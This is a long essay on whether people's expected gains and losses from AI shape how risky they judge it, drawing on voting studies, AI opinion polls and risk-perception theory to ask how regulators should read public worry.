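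Coxon's account counts against this reading. He denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. If the warnings were marketing, there should be more alarm in public than in private. Coxon also said that he was leaving the industry, so he has less reason than a current employee to promote it. But this is one man's testimony, and it would be better to survey AI company staff anonymously and compare their answers with what they say publicly.

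Hubinger's statement is also odd as an advertisement. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", while a company that sells itself on safety would presumably want to say it has the problem under control. He also said he believes Anthropic is trying its best, which is kinder to his employer than Coxon was.

Hubinger could sincerely believe his warnings while his employer benefits from having someone like him give them, and a company could hire and promote people whose honest fears suit its image. To find out whether the company is using the warnings for its own benefit, it would help to know whether it supports laws that would cost it more than its rivals, and whether it publicises its fears more when raising money.

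Hubinger's stake is also more complicated than that of someone who only owns shares. He leads a team whose work matters more if AI is dangerous, so he stands to gain status and purpose when other people see the danger. Fortune reports that people commonly justify working at such a company by saying that no rival will act as responsibly, so it had better get there first. For someone who believes this, a bigger danger makes the work more valuable. Perceived risk and perceived benefit would then rise together, whereas usually one falls as the other rises.

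According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that researchers at the companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If he is right, what they stand to gain hasn't made them see less danger, though it may have made them more willing to accept it. Any motivated reasoning would more likely affect their belief about competitors. That belief may well be true, but it also lets frightened researchers keep their jobs with a clear conscience, so they would have a reason to hold it even if it were false.

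## Do people judge AI by their own stakes or by society's?

Workers who say AI has made them more productive worry less about their jobs, and experts who expect to benefit from AI are more hopeful about its effect on the country. Neither pattern shows that the expected gain causes the optimism. Political scientists have a similar problem with elections. Governments tend to lose votes in bad economic times, but researchers who looked at individual voters had trouble confirming the obvious explanation, that people who have lost money punish the party in power.

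### Votes and wallets

*Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (Kinder and Kiewiet, 1979) analysed how individual Americans voted in congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People who were unhappy with their own finances, or had recently experienced unemployment, were hardly more likely than others to vote against the party in power. Voters' judgements of the national economy mattered much more, especially their views on which party would manage it better. Those judgements had little to do with their own economic troubles.

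*Sociotropic Politics* (1981), a follow-up by the same researchers, contrasts "pocketbook" voters, who vote based on their own finances, with "sociotropic" voters, who vote based on the country's economy. It also examines people whose circumstances had changed, which tests cause better. Voters whose experience of unemployment got worse between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats, who were then in opposition. Other changes in people's finances made little difference.

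The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reached a similar conclusion about policy in a 1991 review. They found that what people stood to gain or lose usually had little effect on their opinions, compared with their party and long-held values. Personal stakes mattered more when they were large, clear and immediate. Smokers know what they would lose under a smoking ban, for example, and homeowners know how much a property tax cut would save them.

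Critics think this understates self-interest. Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that researchers made self-interest look weak by defining it too narrowly and by treating the interests of a person's group as something separate. An article from ProSocial World makes the same case with figures on unemployment benefits. Over half of unemployed people want more spending on these benefits, compared with around a quarter of full-time workers. The two groups also differ in other ways, but needing the money probably explains part of the gap.

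Better data have also made personal finances look more important. Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, linked tax records to a survey of 2,736 people about Sweden's 2010 election. From the survey answers alone, Swedes seemed to vote on the national economy. When the researchers added household income from the tax records, personal finances mattered at least as much. Voters gave most weight to income changes in the government's first year, when it introduced a large tax cut. This fits the idea that stakes matter most when they are clear, since voters could easily tell where the extra money came from.

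Survey answers can hide the effect of personal finances because they measure them badly, and a noisy measure weakens any correlation:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Income and occupational exposure are both rough measures of what someone expects to gain from AI, so their weak links with worry may understate the effect of personal stakes. Suppose the true correlation between stakes and worry is 0.40, but the measure of stakes has a reliability of 0.25, meaning that only a quarter of its variation is real rather than noise. A researcher will then observe a correlation of 0.20. But if the true correlation is zero, better measurement won't raise it.

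Voters who go by the national economy may not be altruistic, either. The clerk at the accounting firm can't tell whether a bad year for him is the government's fault, so he may look at the whole economy to find out. Similarly, if he doesn't know whether AI will take his job, he may go by what he hears about other people's jobs. His view of how AI will affect society would then partly be a prediction of how it will affect him.

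### Are the stakes in AI large, clear and near?

Some workers have a large, near-term stake in AI. US workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average. But few people have a clear stake. About two-thirds of British workers told Green and colleagues that they expected neither to win nor to lose from AI at work. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US adults in which nearly half expected AI to have a somewhat positive (28%) or somewhat negative (19%) effect on their lives, while 16% expected a very negative one.

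It is even less clear how a given law would affect a person's stake. A smoking ban stops the smoker from smoking, but a law requiring safety tests for AI might do nothing for the clerk's job, or might delay for a year the software that replaces him. If Sears and Funk were right, personal stakes should influence views about a data centre next door, or a plan to automate one's own office, more than views about AI regulation in general.

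People also seem to treat danger to society as more than the sum of dangers to individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Some harms, such as damage to elections, could be serious for a country without much affecting the average person in it. Someone thinking of such harms may worry a lot about society whatever her own stake.

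### Wanting AI used and wanting it governed

The most detailed early study of how perceived benefits affect views on AI policy came out before ChatGPT. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021, along with 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. They answered for AI in general and for specific uses such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons.

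O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, scepticism about technology and general risk aversion. They fitted a statistical model in which values and social background affect perceived benefit, and all three affect support. To see what each part contributed, they refitted the model without some of the links.

| Variation in the US public's answers that the model explains | Full model | Without links from values | Without links from benefit to support |
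| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% | 77% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% | 22% |
| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% | 19% |

People who saw more benefit in AI were much more likely to support using it, but perceived benefit made little difference to whether they wanted it managed or regulated. Values mattered much more for that. (The 77% looks like an error but probably reflects how badly the model without benefit fits the data. Removing a real influence shouldn't improve the explanation, so the other figures in that column need some caution too.)

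The master's students provide a rough check. On five-point scales, they rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did and supported its use by 1.17 points more, but their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points. Among the public, people with higher incomes and analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI and were more likely to want it regulated. So the people who expected to gain from AI did not generally want it left unregulated.

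Egalitarianism and risk aversion both predicted more support for AI, although egalitarians and cautious people are usually warier of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. That would also help explain why individualism and egalitarianism, which often predict opposite views, were both associated with seeing more personal benefit. Excluding inattentive respondents barely changed the results, but attentive people can have this tendency too.

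The study is also weak evidence on whether people judge AI by their own stakes or society's, because the public's average ratings of personal and societal benefit did not differ significantly for any use of AI. Most people in 2021 had little experience of AI that they could recognise as such, so they may have answered both questions from the same vague opinion. By 2026, Americans were making more of a distinction. Gottfried and colleagues found them more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on themselves.

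Two surveys from 2026 suggest that the main result still holds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. Seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of a general readiness to use military force. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. Someone who fears an enemy's drones, for example, may want her own country to have them too. Perceiving more risk doesn't always make people less willing to accept it, at least when refusing a technology is also dangerous.

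In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Even if the 14% who didn't support the standards were all among these optimists, about three in five of the optimists must have supported them.

### What else could link gain and worry?

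People who expect to gain from AI might worry less about it for reasons other than their stake. Each possible explanation in the table predicts a different result if researchers change one factor at a time.

| Explanation | A test | Expected result if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expecting to gain reduces worry | Describe the same AI system to everyone, but vary who gains from it | People see less danger when they are the ones who gain |
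| Worry keeps people from using AI and gaining from it | Follow people from before they first use AI | Those who worry at the start use it less and gain less later |
| A general feeling produces both answers | Change how people feel about AI without changing their stake | Perceived benefit rises and perceived risk falls |
| Politics or trust produces both answers | Vary which party or organisation oversees the system | Both answers change, though the system and the stakes are the same |

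Distrust doesn't keep everyone from trying AI. In a February 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all (YouGov, 2026). At least 21% of Americans, or a third of those who had used AI, must therefore be in both groups. But only 23% used AI regularly. People may need to use it regularly before they gain much, and worry could still keep them from doing so.

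Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge AI by a general feeling about it. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT improved people's view of AI, and it can hardly have changed their financial prospects. They may have learned that the tool could save them effort, though, which is a small personal gain. A longer experiment could give some people months of access and training, and record their earnings, working hours and opinions of AI.

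Politics is a more plausible explanation for differences in concern about AI than it was a few years ago. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans now call AI's risks very serious. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, however, conservatives were the more hesitant group about using AI.

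Personal stakes could explain this change only if liberals' prospects had become much worse in three years while conservatives' stayed the same. That could be true to a small extent, since liberals are more likely to have degrees and work in offices. But a Republican also replaced a Democrat as president in 2025, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party to keep AI under control. If that is the reason, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. Kahan and colleagues' account of group identity would also fit the change if liberals have come to associate AI with people they oppose.

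*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses answers from 1,099 US adults in 2023 to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing or banning AI. This kind of analysis can show which of the two is the better predictor. But even with statistical controls for trust, it can't show whether distrust of AI companies leads people to see a high risk or the reverse.

### Changing whose jobs are at stake

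In an experiment reported in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) had some participants read about how technology would affect people who do routine, repetitive work, and others read about its effect on white-collar work. A comparison group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected news about jobs to increase support for regulation, particularly when people read about their own type of job.

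On average, the news about AI had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly, in the direction Heinrich and Witko had predicted. One explanation is that they could see what the news meant for them, which would fit Sears and Funk's point that stakes matter when they are clear. But knowledge was not randomly assigned, so these people may also have differed in education, income or interest in politics, any of which could have made them more responsive.

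The experiment measured support for regulation, which can rise without any change in perceived risk. A worker who reads that AI will transform his office might want a law to protect his job, even if he thinks AI is no more likely to make mistakes than before. Participants also learned about a possible loss, so the result provides little evidence about whether a promised gain would reassure them.

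A more direct experiment could use the accounting firm. Everyone would read about the same invoice system with the same safety record, but some would read that the savings go to the owner, others that they go to staff as higher pay or to clients as lower fees. Researchers would randomly assign participants to imagine being the owner, a clerk or a client, then ask how many leaks they expect over ten years and, separately, whether the firm should use the system. If stakes affect perceived risk, people should expect fewer leaks when the savings go to them. If they expect the same number but are more willing to use the system, their stake affects only how much risk they accept. If clerks expect more leaks when the owner gets the savings than when clients do, resentment is probably affecting their estimates, since clerks gain nothing either way.

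Such an experiment would need to be large. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600. The experiment would also measure how people respond to an imagined stake, which is probably weaker than a real one.

Experiments on AI policy could also vary who receives the gains. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policies whose features varied at random. The features included whether to put innovation or safety first and whether to rely on public oversight or let companies regulate themselves. If the division of gains were added as a feature, researchers could work out how much extra safety people would want in return for a less equal division.

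### Following the same people

A panel, which interviews the same people more than once, can show whether expected gains change before worry does. Suppose a survey measures perceived risk (R) and expected personal benefit (B) in spring and again in summer. Researchers can then estimate two equations:

R in summer = a × R in spring + b × B in spring

B in summer = c × B in spring + d × R in spring

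If b is negative, people who expected more benefit in spring saw less risk in summer than others who had given the same risk rating in spring. Suppose two workers both rate the risk at 6 in spring, but one rates her benefit at 8 and the other rates his at 3. If b is −0.1, her summer risk rating is expected to be half a point lower than his. If d is negative and b is close to zero, the worry probably came before the lower expectations of benefit.

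Bai and Federico applied this kind of analysis to voting in *Retrospective Economic Judgments Predict Individual-Level Changes in Vote Preference in the US*. In two studies that followed people over time, participants' judgements of the national economy predicted later changes in how they planned to vote. This is better evidence that such judgements matter than a correlation from a single survey, although other events could have influenced both the judgements and the voting plans.

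Similar data on AI may already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, and had also interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March. If both rounds asked about gains and dangers from AI, a panel of that size could probably detect a b of about −0.1.

A lasting dislike of AI could still make both b and d negative without either answer causing the other, because both of a person's spring ratings would reflect that dislike. With three or more rounds, researchers could compare each person's worry with their own usual level, which removes stable differences in temperament. It would help even more to study people whose stakes changed for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as employees whose company gave AI tools to some offices before others.

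### Do stakes affect fear of extinction?

If AI killed everyone, the owner and the clerk would both die. The clerk is more likely than the owner to lose his job, which gives him good reason to report a higher risk to jobs but not a higher risk of extinction. If people who expect to gain from AI also fear extinction less, something else must explain it, such as a general feeling about AI, wishful thinking, politics or what they know about the technology.

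In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In their daily lives, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 53% expected more harm than good. These overall results don't show whether people who expected more harm in their own lives were also more likely to be concerned about human survival. Anywhere from about a fifth to all of those who expected more good could have been concerned about survival, as could anywhere from about half to all of those who expected more harm.

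In a March 2026 YouGov survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned about a technology ending the human race (43% compared with 41%). But the question did not mention AI, and having worked in technology is a poor measure of what someone stands to gain from AI, since programmers may well expect to lose from it.

People can expect both great benefits and great harm from AI. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that majorities of Americans saw the benefits of highly advanced AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to. Half thought such AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. That condition probably raised the number, since respondents had to imagine that nobody had dealt with the problem.

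Fear of extinction also seems to have little to do with how high a priority people give AI. In the poll of registered voters that Jain discussed, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They make up about a third of the 6% who ranked AI that high, which is not much more than the 27% among all voters. Only about 180 people ranked AI in their top two, so there may be no real difference. Most of them must have had some other reason, and jobs are an obvious candidate.

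The best causal evidence, from Haslberger and colleagues, suggests that people don't judge AI mainly by their personal stakes. Using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity but had no clear effect on their fears for their own jobs. If personal stakes were the main influence, we would expect the opposite, because most people's stake is their job. Still, the experiment was brief, and none of the 2026 polls shows whether people who expect to gain from AI are less afraid of extinction. Ideology is a better predictor in YouGov's figures, with a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives. Pollsters could learn more by comparing people with the same politics who expect different things from AI in their own lives.

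## Is public worry evidence of danger, of unfairness, or of both?

Worry about AI may depend partly on how dangerous the technology is and partly on how widely people expect to share its gains. Take four invented countries that differ only in those two respects:

| Share of people worried | Gains widely shared | Gains go to a few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is fairly safe | 30% | 50% |
| AI is dangerous | 50% | 70% |

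A poll that finds 50% of people worried fits two of these countries. One needs stricter safety rules, but those would do little for the other, which needs a better way of dividing the money. Real governments have an even harder time telling which they need, because nobody can fill in such a table for them.

Risk scholars have argued for decades about how far governments should act on public worry. They were mostly thinking of chemicals and nuclear power, but their arguments apply to AI too.

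### Fear and misspent money

Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, made the case for experts in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. In his account, the public becomes alarmed about a hazard, Congress responds with strict and detailed laws, and regulators who lack firm data err on the side of caution. The results look arbitrary, which lowers trust and makes the public more alarmed about the next hazard. His best-known example is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, where one company fought an order to spend about $9 million removing the last of the contamination. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days.

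Breyer argued that the same money could have saved lives elsewhere. He proposed a small group of career civil servants, partly protected from politics, who would compare hazards across agencies and move effort to where it does the most good.

The public and experts rank hazards differently. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems. They put indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground) and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution highest and indoor air pollution much lower. If the experts were right, a government that followed the polls would have cleaned up waste dumps, and more people would have died of lung cancer caused by radon.

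The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a psychological explanation in *Misfearing* (2006). He argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks, because they have limited time and attention and rely on mental shortcuts. For example, someone who can easily picture a plane crash will overrate the danger of flying. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he concludes that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. He would have expert agencies estimate the harm, price it by what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, and compare that with the cost of preventing it.

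Deferring to experts works best when they have good estimates. For radon, they can measure levels in houses and count lung cancers. For the worst dangers of AI, they have no past cases to count, and they disagree so widely that a government that deferred to them on catastrophe would still have to choose which experts to follow.

The prices also depend on how much money people have. Poorer people will pay less to avoid the same danger, so unless the agency corrects for this, it will put a lower value on protecting them.

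### What death counts leave out

Paul Slovic, the psychologist behind much of the research on the affect heuristic, argued in *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987) that lay people can estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked to. When asked about "risk", they also consider whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether people can control it, and whether the people exposed to it share in the benefits. Experts' ratings follow expected deaths more closely, so the two groups may agree about the deaths and still disagree about the risk. Slovic thought the public's extra concerns were legitimate.

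The ranking of radon and chemical waste looks more sensible on this view. Radon is natural, a homeowner can test for it and fix it, and nobody profits from it. A company that dumps chemicals saves money and leaves its neighbours with the danger. Still, radon kills people, and a government that ignored it because nobody profits from it would make a bad mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people include such concerns even when researchers tell them not to. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants to rate only the risk of dying from each of 30 items, and the average ratings ran from 17 to 77. An item's risk rating was about 10 points higher for each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale, with eight other characteristics held constant. Slovic could say that being forced to run a risk is part of what people mean by "risk", while Sunstein could say that participants answered a question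 about death wrongly, since a hazard doesn't kill more people because they had no choice about it. The wording of the question favours Sunstein's interpretation. But nine characteristics are a lot to separate with only 30 items, and some of the other results are strange. For example, more controllable hazards came out as riskier.

A defender of expert analysis could also accept everything Slovic says about fairness and still want to assess it separately from danger. If the clerk at the accounting firm rates the invoice system as "high risk" because the owner will keep the savings, better encryption won't help him. The government would do better to count data leaks separately and address who gets the savings by other means, perhaps through taxes or employment law.

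That is a good answer if somebody does deal with the savings. But an agency that may only count harms has no power over profits, and the legislature may never address them. Blocking the system on safety grounds could then be the only way people have to object to how the gains are divided, and a clumsy one, because it would also deprive everyone of the benefits.

### Values or blunders?

In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue that he left out culture. If people's values shape what they find dangerous, as Kahan's work on the white male effect suggests, then fear of a technology expresses those values, and experts who dismiss the fear as irrational also override the values. Kahan and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from the public's ideas of how society should be.

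They also disputed Sunstein's diagnosis. In a 2016 retrospective for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan recalls that Sunstein blamed quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to give power to agencies whose staff would think slowly and carefully. Kahan and other colleagues later tested whether careful thinking helps by asking people to interpret results from an invented study. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. If that is right, clever regulators will have their own biases, but attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results.

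Sunstein replied that culture is one way people get facts wrong. They pick up beliefs from those around them and let their politics influence how they view the evidence. He attributed both to the limited rationality he had described. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews also pervade experts' assessments of risk, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's. But they conceded that if they had seemed to say a democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief about risk, however wrong, they had overstated their position.

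Asking what people would want if they believed the correct facts makes the dispute easier to resolve. Suppose the clerk expects the invoice system to leak every two years and wants the firm to scrap it, but the true rate is once every five years. If he drops his objection when he learns this, it rested on a factual mistake. If he still objects because the owner keeps all the savings, correcting his estimate hasn't addressed his objection, and under Sunstein's own principle the government must listen to him.

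A government can't put a whole country through this test, but it could bring together a few hundred citizens, let them question experts and see which objections survive. Kahan and colleagues favour public deliberation of roughly this kind. The test also fails when nobody knows the facts. If the evidence allows for a leak every three years or every eight, scientists can't determine which figure to plan for, and the people whose records would leak have good reason to want the cautious one.

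Kahan and colleagues themselves say the best defence of Sunstein is that dry cost-benefit calculations may keep groups from using risk laws to declare their way of life better than someone else's. This matters for AI if some opposition to it is really dislike of the people who build it, because a law that punished them might be popular without making anyone safer.

### Risks people choose

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to discover which risks people accept without asking them. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in 1969, assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial and error. If so, accident records would show what those balances were. He compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and their benefit in dollars, and reached two famous results. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about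 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those from electric power. And the risk they accepted seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit:

Acceptable risk = constant × benefit³

If this were right, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data and got very different powers.

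| | Power of the benefit | Risk accepted for twice the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | about 64 times |

The involuntary curve rests on three points: cars, airlines and electricity. Starr had a fourth, natural disasters, but no benefit to assign to it. The two refitted curves also cross, so no single number such as 1,000 describes the gap between them. The individual points are uncertain too. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen used the industry's output instead and got about $100. They still thought that control over a risk and the chance to avoid it are important to whether people accept it.

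Surveys give only weak support for the idea that people accept more risk from more beneficial activities. In the 1978 study that Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated, the correlation between benefit and acceptable risk was 0.42 or 0.31, depending on the group. In their repeat, it was slightly negative and not statistically significant. But the ratings from the repeat are hard to believe, because they imply that people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were content with the risks of smoking.

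Starr's main assumption is also doubtful for a reason that better data can't fix. People may put up with a risk because they can't stop it. A family living beside a power station in 1960 might have breathed its smoke for years without accepting it, but Starr's method would count them as satisfied.

People also tend to gain from the risks they choose. The skier gets the pleasure of skiing, while much of the profit from the power station goes to people who live elsewhere. Some of the difference in how people judge voluntary and involuntary risks could therefore come from who gains. AI poses both kinds of risk. People choose to ask a chatbot for advice, but they don't choose whether a bank uses AI to judge their loan applications, or whether a company builds a system that might escape human control.

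### When may one person put another at risk?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough gain for one person can justify a risk to another. Suppose the accounting firm has 200 clients. The invoice system saves the owner $40,000 a year, and everyone agrees that it will leak once every five years, at a cost of $500 to each client. The yearly sum is

$40,000 − 200 × ($500 ÷ 5) = $20,000

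The system passes the test. But each client expects to lose $100 a year, and if the owner doesn't lower her fees, the clients get nothing in return.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the owner's gain doesn't justify exposing the clients to risk. He starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would make ordinary life impossible, because nobody could drive a car. So he allows exceptions, but only when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly all of them are better off than if nobody could drive.

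A client could therefore agree with the owner about every fact and still reject the invoice system without making a mistake. The owner could meet her objection by cutting each client's fee by $120 a year. That would cost $24,000, leaving the owner with $16,000 and each client $20 better off.

For Hansson, the client must benefit from the whole "system" of risks, but she needn't benefit from each risk separately. She may get nothing from her accountant's software but still get better treatment from a hospital whose AI puts other patients' records at risk. This is his answer to the obvious objection that he gives everyone a veto, since almost any technology leaves somebody worse off.

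That answer makes the rule more workable but also much harder to apply. Someone has to add up all the ways in which AI helps and endangers her, which requires the kind of expert estimates that Breyer and Sunstein wanted. Her own expectations aren't enough. If the Americans who expect AI to affect them negatively are right, they have a strong complaint on Hansson's view, but some of them may be wrong. People also disagree about what counts as fair. If AI makes the clerk $10 a year better off and the owner $1 million, it works to the clerk's advantage, but he could still reasonably say that he deserves more.

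### What stakes do to worry, and to calm

If the clerk expects more leaks because he stands to lose his job, part of his estimate reflects the threat to his job rather than the likelihood of a leak. The more such stakes influence perceived risk, the less accurately public worry measures danger. Sunstein could treat this as another blunder for experts to filter out.

But the owner's calm is no more reliable than the worry of people with nothing to gain, and the experimental evidence against it is, if anything, better. In the replication by Efendić and colleagues, news of large benefits lowered perceived risk, but news of small ones didn't raise it. A regulator who discounts that worry should discount the calm of people with a lot to gain at least as heavily.

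Most AI experts expect to gain from AI, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to replace public judgement. Breyer's civil servants would need to understand the technology without hoping to profit from it, but people who understand it can earn far more at AI companies. A government could forbid its staff to own shares in those companies or to work for them soon after leaving government. These rules would reduce the number of applicants but make the staff's advice more valuable.

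Opposite errors can cancel out in an average, but only if the group has the right mix of people. Suppose the system will leak four times in 20 years, and each owner expects two leaks while each clerk expects six. One owner and one clerk average four, the correct number. One owner and nine clerks average 5.6, and nine owners and one clerk average 2.4. A poll of the public is probably a little like the group with more clerks, because more Americans expect AI to harm them than to help them. A panel of AI experts is more like the group with more owners. Neither the poll nor the panel is a neutral starting point, and the truth need not lie halfway between them.

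Researchers have mostly found that expected gains and losses have modest effects on worry about AI, and many people who expect to gain from AI still worry about it. Even after discounting for these effects, public worry can therefore be some evidence of danger, especially when people have seen the technology fail.

The more people's worry about AI depends on what they stand to gain or lose, the better evidence it is of how they expect the gains to be shared. This supports Slovic's view that public judgements contain something that death counts omit. However, expecting to lose is different from being treated unfairly. A translator who loses her work to AI has a grievance if a company trained its system on her translations without paying her. A lawyer who charged very high fees for filling in simple forms loses income too, but his clients may have had the grievance. A poll would count both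 as worried, but people would still have to argue about what each deserves.

A lack of public worry is also poor evidence of fairness. Few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI, even though most expect it to widen inequality. A government that waited for people to worry before looking at how the gains are shared could miss a real problem.

Stakes also change the dispute about values. A conflict over money is usually easier to settle than one over ways of life, because the owner can offer the clients lower fees. The clerk's interests should also be considered even if his beliefs are wrong, since people in a democracy may vote for what is good for them. But that is no reason to accept his estimate of how often the system leaks.

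### Would people with no stake judge better?

Courts exclude jurors who stand to gain from the verdict. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to know how dangerous AI is should listen to people who will neither gain nor lose from it.

A person with no stake has an advantage in judging how large a danger is, because she has no motive to exaggerate it or play it down. But she also has little reason to find out about it. The clerk has watched the invoice system make mistakes, and the owner knows what the supplier promised, while a stranger may know only what she has read in the news. Courts deal with this by calling people with a stake as witnesses and letting others weigh what they say. A citizens' panel on AI could do the same.

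Relying on people with no stake in AI would leave most other sources of bias in place. They would still have party loyalties and long-held values, which Sears and Funk found usually matter more than self-interest. Such people would also be hard to find, since someone who expects no benefit from AI could still be harmed if it caused a disaster.

The case for disinterested judges is much weaker when the question is whether to accept a risk. In Hansson's view, the people exposed to the risk are the ones owed a justification. A stranger who thinks the clients should put up with the leaks is waiving a claim that isn't hers. She may still be useful as an arbitrator when the owner and the clients can't agree on a discount.

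### What lawmakers hear from polls

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar share for February, 63%, although 16% of respondents were not sure.

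A person could choose "too fast" because companies don't test their systems properly, because workers need more time to retrain, or because a new data centre might raise her electricity bill, so the answer doesn't measure perceived risk. The same person can also worry about both his own stake and the danger to everyone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people.

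The poll's questions about priorities are more informative. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, so people weren't simply calling everything important. Keeping AI under human control is mostly about danger, and protecting workers is mostly about who loses. Judging by these answers, the public wants the government to deal with both.

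Politics may also account for some of the 64%. In a poll that YouGov (2026) conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a different pollster put the shares at about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. AI almost certainly did not become safer only for Republicans. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, but some Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who has argued against slowing AI down on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. Any part of the gap that comes from following him would be evidence of party loyalty rather than of danger or unfairness.

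Politicians can ignore such polls. Trump opposes a slowdown although most adults think AI is moving too fast and 67% disapprove of his handling of it. Politicians can also cite public opinion to support a law. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, its explanatory memorandum reported general agreement on the need for action, based on an online consultation. The consultation received 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. Anyone could respond, so it attracted people who cared enough to write, often because they had something to gain or lose. A poll of randomly chosen adults represents the public far better. But people who respond to a consultation can explain what they fear, so officials can tell someone who fears a wrong diagnosis from someone who fears losing her job.

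## How should a regulator read a survey of AI risk?

Regulators often have to compare this year's average worry about AI with last year's, and the comparison can mislead them even if everyone answers honestly. The average shifts when people see more danger, but it also shifts when more people expect to gain from AI.

### Worry can fall while the danger stays the same

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people rate the risk of AI from 0 to 10, and everyone's answer follows the same rule:

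Reported worry = hazard as judged − ½ × expected gain

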